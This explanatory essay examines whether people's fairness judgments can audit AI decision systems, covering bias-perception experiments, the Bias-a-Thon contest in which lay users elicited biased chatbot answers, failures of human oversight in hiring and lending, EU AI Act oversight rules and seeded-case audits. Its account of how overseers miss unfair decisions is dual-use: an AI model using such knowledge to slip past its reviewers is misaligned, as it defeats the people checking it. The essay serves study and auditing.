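Ochmann and colleagues list earlier studies in which people thought humans fairer than algorithms, others that found the reverse and others that found no difference. The belief that machines apply the same rules to everyone and ignore individual circumstances could explain much of this disagreement. People who fear prejudice will count this in the machine's favour, as in Bonezzi and Ostinelli's research, while those who want their particular situation considered will count it against the machine. Before the holiday-rental experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out property. Thirteen of them judged benevolence by whether a human took part, and described AI alone as rigid and lacking in empathy.

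The wording of the question therefore affects how fair people say a machine is. Asking whether a decision was biased prompts people to think about equal treatment, which machines have a good reputation for. If people are asked whether they were treated fairly, they also consider respect and attention to the individual, and machines are thought to be bad at both. An applicant could, without contradiction, think a machine less prejudiced than a recruiter but feel less fairly treated by it.

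In the loan experiment, participants saw every mistake, and their ratings of the model and the analyst diverged only after they had seen one. This complicates the expectation that the label also matters less when people know more about the decision. Participants may have expected a machine to be consistent and so been more disappointed by its mistakes than by the analyst's. Many of the other experiments gave people no information about errors, so their ratings reflect what people expect of machines in general.

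The effect also depends on what people compare the machine with. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study of complex decisions in which participants preferred a human working with an algorithm to a human alone, but only if each participant saw both arrangements. Real applicants usually see only one, and they may compare it with a recruiter who once treated them well or badly.

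## Whether people notice unfairness that is present

The decision test checks whether people's fairness judgments change accordingly when a system becomes more or less fair. People can fail it in three ways. In a failure of *attention*, they overlook signs of unfairness that are on the screen. In a failure of *evidence*, they have not seen enough to tell. In a failure of *standards*, they see the unequal treatment but do not consider it unfair. All three can produce the same high fairness rating, but they need different remedies. A clearer chart might help someone who overlooked a gap, but not someone who thinks the gap is justified.

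### Faces in the training data

An AI system that learns from a lopsided set of labelled examples can become biased. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether lay people realise this. They built 12 versions of a prototype that supposedly read emotions from faces, and showed them to 769 people in three online experiments. Participants saw examples of the training faces and said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally.

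| Experiment | Training faces |
|---|---|
| 1 | Happy faces mostly white, sad faces mostly Black |
| 2 | Some races missing, for example only white faces for both emotions |
| 3 | Five versions: happy white and sad Black; happy Black and sad white; all white; all Black; race unrelated to emotion |

Most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias, according to the Penn State press release *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They generally became suspicious only when they saw the system misread Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly.

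*Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with a similar prototype. Some of the 430 participants saw the system classify two white faces correctly and two Black faces incorrectly, while others saw it classify all four correctly. On a scale from 1 to 7, perceived racial bias averaged 4.07 in the first group and 1.70 in the second.

The difference is large, but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant who saw the errors was undecided. That was reasonable after seeing only four faces, because two errors made at random among two white and two Black faces would both fall on the Black faces one time in six. No group saw one error on a white face and one on a Black face, so the experiment can't show how much of the suspicion came from the racial pattern and how much from the errors themselves.

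Participants had also seen a sample of the training data with either accurate or inaccurate labels. Those who found the data credible generally thought the system was more competent, but not if they had seen the biased errors. Even then, they were more willing to follow its advice than people who doubted the data. Some people may therefore notice a bias and still rely on the system.

### Whether skewed data are already unfair

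Skewed training data do not necessarily lead to unfair decisions. Participants who saw only the training faces had not seen the system treat anyone unequally. Its developers might have corrected for the skew, or it might have learned to use mouths and eyes rather than race. Participants who answered that the system treated the races equally could therefore have been right, and those who waited to see its errors were relying on better evidence.

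This objection is weakest for the version in which all the happy faces were white and all the sad ones Black. In those data, skin colour predicts the label just as well as a smile does, so the system could learn to use either. A participant who understood this had good reason to worry that the system was using skin colour, but could not be certain of it.

Sundar told Penn State that people missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face", which would be a failure of attention. But participants could instead have noticed the pattern without knowing that a system might learn from it. Asking them which race most of the sad faces belonged to would help separate these explanations. Participants who answered correctly would need to learn how training works, and the rest would need a clearer display.

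In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, mainly when all the unhappy faces were Black. They seem to have been alert to a pattern that could harm their own group, much as Jakob and colleagues' participants flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones. A general readiness to call AI systems biased can't fully explain the difference, because it would have affected their views of the other versions too. Being better at detecting skewed data can't fully explain it either, because race predicts emotion just as well when all the unhappy faces are white.

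People respond to the make-up of training data when it is pointed out to them. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found, in an experiment with 597 people, that participants had higher expectations of fairness and more trust when they saw signs of racial diversity among the training faces or the people who labelled them. But Chen and Sundar also cite an earlier study of their own in which users could not tell racially balanced data from imbalanced data. A company might therefore gain trust by advertising diverse data and lose little by not mentioning that its data lack diversity.

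### How many decisions it takes to see a gap

Even a perfectly attentive person needs enough decisions to look at. Suppose a system approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and an observer sees *n* randomly chosen decisions about each group. The gap in this sample will vary by chance around the true 10 points, with a standard error of

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / *n*] = 0.7 / √*n*.

With five decisions from each group, the standard error of the observed gap is 31 points, three times the true gap. Group A will have more approvals in 50% of such samples, the groups will tie in 24%, and group B will have more in 26%, so about a quarter of observers would see a gap in the wrong direction.

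Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To meet both conditions, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

*n* = (2.8 × 0.7 / 0.1)² ≈ 385.

The observer needs about 385 decisions from each group, or 770 in all. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| Approval rates (A / B) | Decisions needed from each group |
|---|---|
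| 60% / 55% | about 1,530 |
| 60% / 50% | about 385 |
| 60% / 40% | about 95 |
| 60% / 30% | about 40 |

These figures assume equal numbers from each group. If only one applicant in ten belongs to group B, detecting the 10-point gap takes about 2,170 decisions. The figures also assume that the observer remembers and counts every case accurately. They cover only whether approval rates differ, and an observer who wanted to know whether equally qualified people had equal chances would usually need more cases.

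A rejected applicant sees one decision. Participants in the experiments described earlier usually saw more, but still far too few to reliably detect a gap between the groups. Dodge and colleagues showed each person six predictions, Mok and colleagues showed ten, and Goyal and colleagues showed 20. With 20 decisions split evenly between the groups, an ideal observer would detect the 10-point gap only about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants the model's approval rates.

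The limit applies to standards that compare groups. When a rule defines what each person deserves, one case can be enough to reveal unfairness. In Jakob and colleagues' study, denying a raise to an employee with an average score of 4 was clearly unjust, regardless of how other employees were treated.

People can also share what they have seen. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, a study of how people of different genders regard chatbots, describes users who had not encountered bias themselves but knew of it from Reddit or friends. Sharing gives people more cases, but not a random sample, because people are more likely to post a shocking result than an ordinary one. A thousand complaints can justify an investigation without showing how large a gap between groups is, or whether there is one. In the Apple Card case, the regulator had to analyse the bank's own data to check the complaints.

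### What people find when they can probe

A person who can submit test cases needs to see far fewer decisions. Suppose the whole 10-point gap arises because the AI rejects one in ten group B applicants solely because of their group. A tester could submit the same application twice, changing only the group, and each pair would have a 10% chance of exposing the difference. With 16 pairs, which require 32 decisions instead of 770, the tester would have an 81% chance of finding at least one example.

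This works only if the system reliably gives the same answer to the same application and responds to group membership itself, not to a proxy such as attendance at a women's college.

Job applicants rarely get to run such tests, but anyone can question a public chatbot. In 2023 Penn State held the Bias-a-Thon, a 20-day contest in which students and staff looked for biased answers from generative AI tools. The 52 contestants submitted 75 valid entries, each with a screenshot and an explanation of the bias. Guo, Venkit and colleagues analysed the results in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024).

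A single screenshot might show a chance result, so they rewrote 66 entries in a standard form and ran each one 20 times on nine language models. By their criteria, 53 were reproducible. These covered eight types of bias: gender; race, ethnicity and religion; age; disability; language; history; culture; and politics.

The criteria were easy to meet. In 35 of the entries, a model had to choose between two options, and the entry passed if any of the nine models chose the same option at least 15 times out of 20. If all nine had chosen at random, an entry would have passed about 32% of the time. The other 31 entries passed if any model gave a single biased answer. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the results, because several models strongly favoured one option on average. But a consistent preference need not be unfair. For example, one contestant complained that a chatbot would rather hire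 a language model than a student to analyse data.

The contest's winning entry found that chatbots judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than those with acne, and people with high cheekbones more employable than those with low ones. Amulya Yadav, the contest's organiser, described such results in Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* as blind spots in earlier research and said the contest had revealed "a completely fresh set of biases". The paper is more restrained, noting that the reproducible biases still concerned matters such as occupations, crime and hiring, where researchers had reported bias for years.

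The contest shows that people without specialist training can find real biases when they have a reason to look. It doesn't show how often they notice bias in ordinary use, because contestants were competing for prizes of up to $1,000 and submitted only their successes. It also doesn't measure how well they can tell biased systems from unbiased ones, since nobody asked them to examine an unbiased system as well.

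### Comparing results side by side

Researchers have also built tools to help users look for bias. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to examine Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The students could view the results of two requests side by side, read examples of earlier findings and see which topics others had covered. They wrote 164 reports.

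One student, who came from Pakistan, saw nothing wrong with the program's images of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside its images of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. The student reported the difference as unfair. The first set of images showed no sign of unequal treatment by itself, so the comparison supplied missing evidence. Other students went back through their earlier results and noticed harms they had overlooked, so their difficulty was closer to inattention than to a lack of evidence.

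About 74% of the reports compared results from different requests. This suggests that comparison helped, but the tool was designed to encourage it and no group in the study used a plainer tool. *MIRAGE* (2025) tested a similar idea, showing users images from several models at once, but with only five people.

Users can also know what to look for from their own experience. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier study as a case of users finding problems that expert auditors had missed. In that study, people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and identified stereotypes of disabled people as sad, lonely and incapable wheelchair users. In the WeAudit study, 10 people who evaluate generative AI for companies read the students' reports and found them useful, particularly the explanations of who might be harmed and why.

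The students also overlooked some kinds of unfairness. Of the 205 labels they used to identify affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, and some combinations, such as disability with education, appeared in no report. Students who read more of the example findings reported more problems for each request they tried, but many of these were close variations on the examples. Other readers found dozens of the reports hard to interpret. One company employee suggested paying bonuses for exploring neglected topics.

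Users may also be more independent than professional auditors. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search results, argues that commercial incentives may discourage auditors from challenging the status quo. But both users and experts may miss problems that develop as a system adapts to one person. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that simulated tests take place outside real use. If a chatbot gradually learned to give one user worse advice, that user might have no other version to compare it with, and a tester with a new account might never see the problem.

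### Gaps that people see and accept

People may also see a difference clearly and find it acceptable. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model played people of different races, genders and political views, with 20 invented characters in each group. The characters chose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations, such as whether to complete the census online. The researchers collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

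They then showed 500 Americans pairs of these cases, with a short description of the largest gap between groups, and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed a review for AI bias. Across 8,010 choices, participants gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every character in a group had acted alike. They gave somewhat higher priority to larger gaps when the groups differed in politics (a correlation of 0.26), but the size of the gap hardly mattered for race (0.04) or gender (0.06).

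Participants' written explanations suggest why. Many treated the characters' choices as claims about real people and judged whether those claims were believable. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". Some people even flagged a case because it contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called their children's caregivers more often than female characters did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children.

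The weak correlations should be interpreted with some caution. With only 20 characters in each group, a gap usually had to reach 20 to 30 points to be statistically significant, so participants never compared large gaps with small ones. They were also choosing what to review first, so they could have passed over a case they thought was unfair but unimportant. People who saw the same pair chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Participants' explanations are better evidence of their standards than the rankings are, but they came from 88 people, and only 13 of the 451 explanations openly endorsed a stereotype.

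Accepting a difference is not always a mistake. Liberals and conservatives differ in some of their choices, so a simulation that made them identical would be inaccurate. The participants in Tong and colleagues' study who preferred the unequal cancer detector, and those in Dodge and colleagues' study who accepted the use of race, were judging by their own standards, so more evidence of unequal treatment might not have changed their minds.

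Alexander and colleagues suggest asking people whether they would want an AI agent to make decisions for them based on their race. This separates the question of whether a pattern is realistic from the question of whether a system should act on it. Someone may believe that women are on average more cautious about strangers and still not want software to assume that a particular woman is. They also recommend involving members of the groups concerned and recording disagreements alongside the overall ranking. Characters described as non-binary repeatedly chose the more private option, but participants often found this plausible and gave gender cases the lowest priority. Ranking by majority opinion would leave those cases near the bottom even if many non-binary people objected to the portrayal.

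## Whether human perception can serve as an audit of AI decisions

An *audit* is a systematic check of whether a system's behaviour meets a stated standard. Many organisations rely on something looser. They count complaints, survey the people they have decided about, and ask an *overseer*, an employee who can override the AI system, to sign off its decisions. If complaints are rare, the survey scores are good and the overseer seldom objects, managers may conclude that the decisions are fair. The experiments on charts, explanations and avatars support an argument against that conclusion:

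1. Overseers and decision subjects judge largely from what the interface shows them.
2. Their judgments change with the presentation even when the decisions stay the same.
3. Their judgments respond only weakly to real unfairness.
4. The organisation that deploys the system chooses the presentation.

Complaints, satisfaction scores and sign-off would then be weak evidence that the decisions are fair.

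Not flagging a decision is weak evidence that a reviewer saw a fair one, and how weak depends on how much more often reviewers stay silent about fair decisions than about unfair ones. In the invented comparison of three hiring interfaces, reviewers who read plain text stayed silent about 70% of fair decisions and 40% of unfair ones, so silence was 1.75 times as likely after a fair decision. Warmer wording reduced this ratio to 1.4 (85% of fair decisions against 60% of unfair ones), and showing similar applicants raised it to 3.4 (85% against 25%). The table shows what a manager could infer from silence if one decision in ten were unfair.

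| Interface | Unfair share of all decisions | Unfair share of unflagged decisions | Unfair share of flagged decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10% | 6% | 18% |
| Warmer wording | 10% | 7% | 23% |
| Similar applicants shown | 10% | 3% | 36% |

When a company words its AI decisions more warmly, reviewers flag only those that look worst. A lack of complaints is therefore weaker evidence that the decisions are fair, but each complaint is more likely to indicate a serious problem. A company that has cut its complaints by rewriting its letters should investigate the remaining complaints more carefully.

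### Whether professionals do better

Most participants in the experiments were students or crowd workers judging invented cases. Recruiters and loan officers have training and experience, so the results may not apply to them. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

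First, 528 members of the public in the two countries acted as applicants. To simulate a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well, with a "generic" and a "fair" model for hiring and another pair for lending. The generic models used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. The fair models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

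The professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well one of the people they picked had performed. Of these professionals, 460 chose alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The grades made the discrimination explicit, with two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female" in the paper's example. The researchers also told those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

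*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals it studied were no more likely to follow fair AI models than discriminatory ones, and that they gave both kinds similar fairness ratings.

However, the professionals hardly followed either kind of model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment was therefore unlikely to reveal a preference for the fair model. The similar fairness ratings are harder to explain. Some professionals may have ignored the warning. Others may not have considered the model unfair, since before the task only 17% had said that an applicant's gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% had said this about nationality.

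The overseers also had a financial reason to accept the discrimination. Bankers who used the generic model chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while the borrowers it recommended repaid 120. This advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers tested the models on the same applicants they had used to train them. An overseer who cared only about pay should have followed the advice even after noticing the bias. Employers create the same conflict when they reward recruiters only for results.

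The models influenced whom the professionals chose. Those who chose alone favoured women and Germans. Those with a fair model still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women, and those with a generic model chose Italians less often. The conference paper reports that the generic models turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, whereas the results section of the full report describes only a weaker preference for women overall, with a reversal among male professionals.

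The professionals' own preferences about applicants also affected their choices, and the effect was about as large with either kind of model as with no model. Because the professionals could override the model, their biases affected decisions even when the model was fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Centre's team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

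The experiment only partly answers the objection about trained overseers. Experience in banking or HR does little to help predict how well a stranger adds up numbers, and the professionals who chose alone did no better than chance. They also had only the screen to go on. Overseers with their own sources of information can do better. Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scored reports of child neglect. Those staff could also draw on what the caller had told them. So most decision subjects judge from the interface, but overseers do so only when they can't check the facts elsewhere.

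### Small effects and real detection

Many presentation effects are small, and some may not exist. Matching an avatar to the applicant's race and gender explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the advantage of text over bar charts did not appear in a second experiment. Effects of this size may be negligible in an average rating, but they matter more for complaints, because only the most dissatisfied people complain. Suppose that dissatisfaction follows a normal curve and the top 5% complain. If a new interface lowered everyone's dissatisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations without changing any decisions, 3.3% would complain, a drop of about a third.

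In the experiment on loan charts, a busier chart reduced perceived bias almost as much as a fairer model did. When the two effects are this similar, it is hard to tell from a change in the ratings whether the presentation or the decisions have changed. Presentation does not always affect perceived fairness, but a company can't know whether its own interface does until it has tested it.

The claim that people respond only weakly to unfairness has substantial exceptions. Participants in the study of pay raises caught about three-quarters of the unjust decisions. Contestants in the Bias-a-Thon found dozens of reproducible biases in chatbots, and most users of the job-matching dashboard named the group that the system disadvantaged most. These people had a clear standard and the relevant facts, or could run their own comparisons. People who missed the skew in a set of training faces, or the significance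 of a women's college in a list of factors, lacked some of these advantages.

The weak response therefore reflects the conditions that most applicants and many overseers face, not a fixed limit of human judgment. An organisation could improve those conditions, but it would then have to measure whether the changes worked. Noticing a problem is also not enough, since in the recruitment experiment, people who distrusted a model overrode its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

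### Who chooses the screen

A company can make its decisions look fairer than they are without bad intentions. It could test two rejection letters, keep the one that draws fewer complaints, and repeat this every few months. Each step would seem like good customer service, but over time the company would select the wording that best discourages complaints, justified or not. A software vendor may choose the wording on the overseer's screen in the same way, and it also benefits if its customers' staff rarely find fault with the product.

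Regulators could require every lender to use the same letter, much as they prescribe the format of nutrition labels. Complaint rates would then be easier to compare because no lender could get fewer complaints through better wording, though rates might still differ between lenders with different kinds of customers. Regulators still would not know how many complaints to expect about a fair lender, because the official letter would itself affect how readily people complain. Applicants would also still lack evidence about how the lender treats others.

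Regulators would help more by prescribing the content of the letters than their style. For instance, they could require each letter to include the approval rates for different groups, calculated the same way by every lender. The warning that turned investors away from a fair model suggests that regulators should also test their official labels, since people may follow a label rather than the data beside it.

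### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight central to its regulation of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit. According to the European Commission's annotated *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias (over-reliance on the machine).

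The article does not set a standard screen or a minimum share of bad decisions that overseers must catch. It also does not mention the opposite problem, in which overseers reject a fair recommendation because of their own prejudice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment found more of this than of blind obedience. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, because warning professionals about discrimination did not make them follow the generic models any less than the fair ones.

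*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points to an uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between the providers who build a system and the deployers who use it. The division matters because some of the causes lie in the workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review in an hour. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports Green's remark that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

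Article 86 of the Act entitles someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a decision if they don't know why the company made it. This argument is strong for errors such as an incorrect income figure or a misread qualification, but weaker for discrimination between groups, because Article 86 does not entitle applicants to information about anyone else's result.

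In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change. But the right applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the postponed rules include those for classifying systems. It is therefore uncertain how much applicants can use Article 86 before December 2027.

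The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore keep using an existing hiring model, unchanged, without ever coming under Article 14.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Second, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the human who supposedly prevents harm. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

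The Allegheny case shows that the first flaw is not universal, and Green's proposal allows for such exceptions. It would move the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. It could pass this test if its staff catch most errors, but not if they merely click "approve".

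The AI Act could develop in a similar direction, depending on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a screen has an override button and that staff have read about automation bias, but finding out whether staff use the button in the right cases requires a test with known answers.

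### Audits of the system itself

The simplest way to avoid presentation effects is to examine the decisions without asking people to judge them. A *statistical audit* compares approval or error rates between groups, as the New York regulator did for the Apple Card after adjusting for credit characteristics.

An auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, and companies often lack this information or fear that collecting it is illegal. In Europe, the 2026 amendment allows deployers as well as providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the wider permission creates no such duty for others.

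Audit reports can also present the same results in different ways. If a bank approves 98% of men and 96% of women, it can report that women's approval rate is 98% of men's, or that it rejects women twice as often as men. Both statements are true, but a board that sees only one may reach a different conclusion depending on which it sees. The auditor can limit this problem by choosing the measure and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results.

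*Paired cases* provide a more direct test of unequal treatment. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 applications, each under both a woman's and a man's name, and the model rejects only the woman's version of 40 and only the man's version of 10. The approval rates differ by three percentage points, and because the applications are otherwise identical, this is more than four standard errors from zero:

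(40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2.

If the auditor instead compared 1,000 women with 1,000 different men, and the model approved about half of each group, a three-point gap would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Paired cases that differ only in gender miss proxies for it, such as a career break or a degree from a women's college. If the auditor changes those as well, the two applicants no longer have the same record, and someone has to decide whether a difference in treatment is justified. An auditor who runs paired tests alongside a statistical audit can distinguish a model that responds directly to gender from one whose gender gap arises in some other way.

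### Audits of the people who check it

Some judgments still need people, for example whether an unusual career is relevant to a job. An auditor can reduce the influence of presentation by giving these reviewers the application and the decision but hiding the avatar, the wording of the letter, and whether a human or a machine decided. This *blind review* prevents a friendly avatar from making a bad decision look better, but it can't correct the reviewers' own prejudices. It is also the wrong method for judging whether applicants were treated with respect, since it hides what they might find disrespectful. A separate group that sees exactly what the applicant saw should judge that.

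With *randomised formats*, the company assigns each case at random to one of several interfaces and compares the numbers of complaints or overrides. This measures the presentation effect in real use, where people have something at stake. It cannot show which format leads to better judgments, because that requires cases with known answers.

A *seeded-case audit* plants such cases among the real ones. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Suppose the company in the hiring example has overseers who check 4,000 of its model's rejections every three months. The auditor first asks three experienced recruiters to read old applications without seeing the model's verdicts. The auditor then selects 400 applications on which all three agree, 200 from people who deserved an interview and 200 from people who did not.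 The auditor changes the names and other identifying details and enters all 400 as new rejections, half of which are unfair by the recruiters' standard.

The auditor mixes the fictitious cases with the real rejections and randomly assigns half of each type to plain text and half to warmer wording. The overseers know that some cases are fictitious, but not which ones. The three recruiters then examine every real rejection that an overseer flagged, without knowing which version that overseer saw. The results might look like this.

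| | Plain text | Warmer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Planted unfair rejections flagged | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Planted fair rejections flagged | 10 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Real rejections flagged | 240 of 2,000 | 106 of 2,000 |
| Real flags that the recruiters confirm as unfair | 50 | 30 |
| Estimated unfair rejections among the real ones | 100 | 100 |

The last row is the number of confirmed flags divided by the share of planted unfair rejections that the overseers caught. With plain text, they caught half, so the 50 confirmed cases are probably about half of a total of 100. With warmer wording, they caught 30% and there were 30 confirmed cases, so the estimated total is also about 100.

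The model was equally unfair in both halves, but the overseers missed about 70 unfair rejections with the warmer wording, compared with 50 with plain text. Their sensitivity hardly differed (*d′* was 1.28 and 1.23), so the warmer wording mainly made them more reluctant to object. If the company had counted only the flags, it would have seen them fall by more than half and might have concluded that the model had become fairer. The company should return to plain text for its overseers, though it can still send applicants a courteous letter. It should also be concerned that the overseers miss half of the clear mistakes even with plain text.

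The estimates are rough because they rest on only 100 planted cases. If the measured hit rate is 50%, the true hit rate could easily be between 40% and 60%, which would put the number of unfair rejections between 83 and 125. For the warmer wording, the range is about 77 to 143. The audit can detect a 20-point difference between the two hit rates, which is nearly three standard errors. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 385 planted unfair cases for each format.

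A larger problem is that planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. The auditor chose applications on which three recruiters agreed, and overseers probably find those clearer than average. If they catch only a quarter of the real unfair rejections, the 50 confirmed cases come from a total of 200, not 100. Adding borderline cases would make the test more realistic, but the recruiters would disagree about which of these were unfair. The planted cases also raise the share of unfair rejections from 5% to 9%, which may make overseers more alert than usual. And if all three recruiters share a prejudice against career breaks, the audit will count the resulting rejections as fair.

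To test the overseers for bias, the auditor can also randomly give half of the planted applicants women's names and half men's. But with 50 unfair cases for each gender in one format, a gap in hit rates would have to be nearly 30 percentage points to show up reliably. The company could combine several audits to find smaller gaps, and use a statistical audit to look for unequal treatment by the model.

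### What only people can report

None of these methods can replace an applicant's account of how the company treated them. If many applicants describe the letters as insulting, that is direct evidence that the company was disrespectful. Satisfaction scores are useful if the company asks about treatment separately and compares people who received the same result.

Applicants are also the best source of evidence about missing reasons. A lawyer can check that a letter contains an explanation, but not that its readers understood it. The company could ask rejected applicants to state in their own words why it turned them down and what they could correct or dispute. This is a better test than asking whether the explanation was clear, because people given empty reasons often feel they understand. It would also be a sensible check on whether explanations under Article 86 are "meaningful".

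Applicants know facts about themselves that the model and the auditor may lack. Someone who worked at a job for seven years can see at once that a record of two years is wrong. A complaint like this is strong evidence of an error, and the company can check it against a document. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that the records are correct, because many people never learn which facts the company used.

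Auditors also need people's opinions to choose the standard for judging a system. They can use data to measure how many women a penalty for career breaks excludes, and perhaps how well the penalty predicts performance, but not to decide whether an employer should accept that exclusion. Lindermayr and colleagues plan to interview caseworkers, applicants, citizens and developers about which inputs they consider legitimate, and want to combine computational audits with structured assessments by users. Combining the two makes sense if users help choose the standard and report how they were treated, while the computational audit checks whether the decisions meet the standard.

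The answers an organisation gets depend on whom it asks and when. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who generally saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, though they wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI system. Asking only overseers would therefore tend to reproduce the employer's existing standard. Applicants have a different bias, since their own result strongly affects what they consider fair. A company could reduce that bias by asking them about career breaks when they apply, before they know whether they have an interview.
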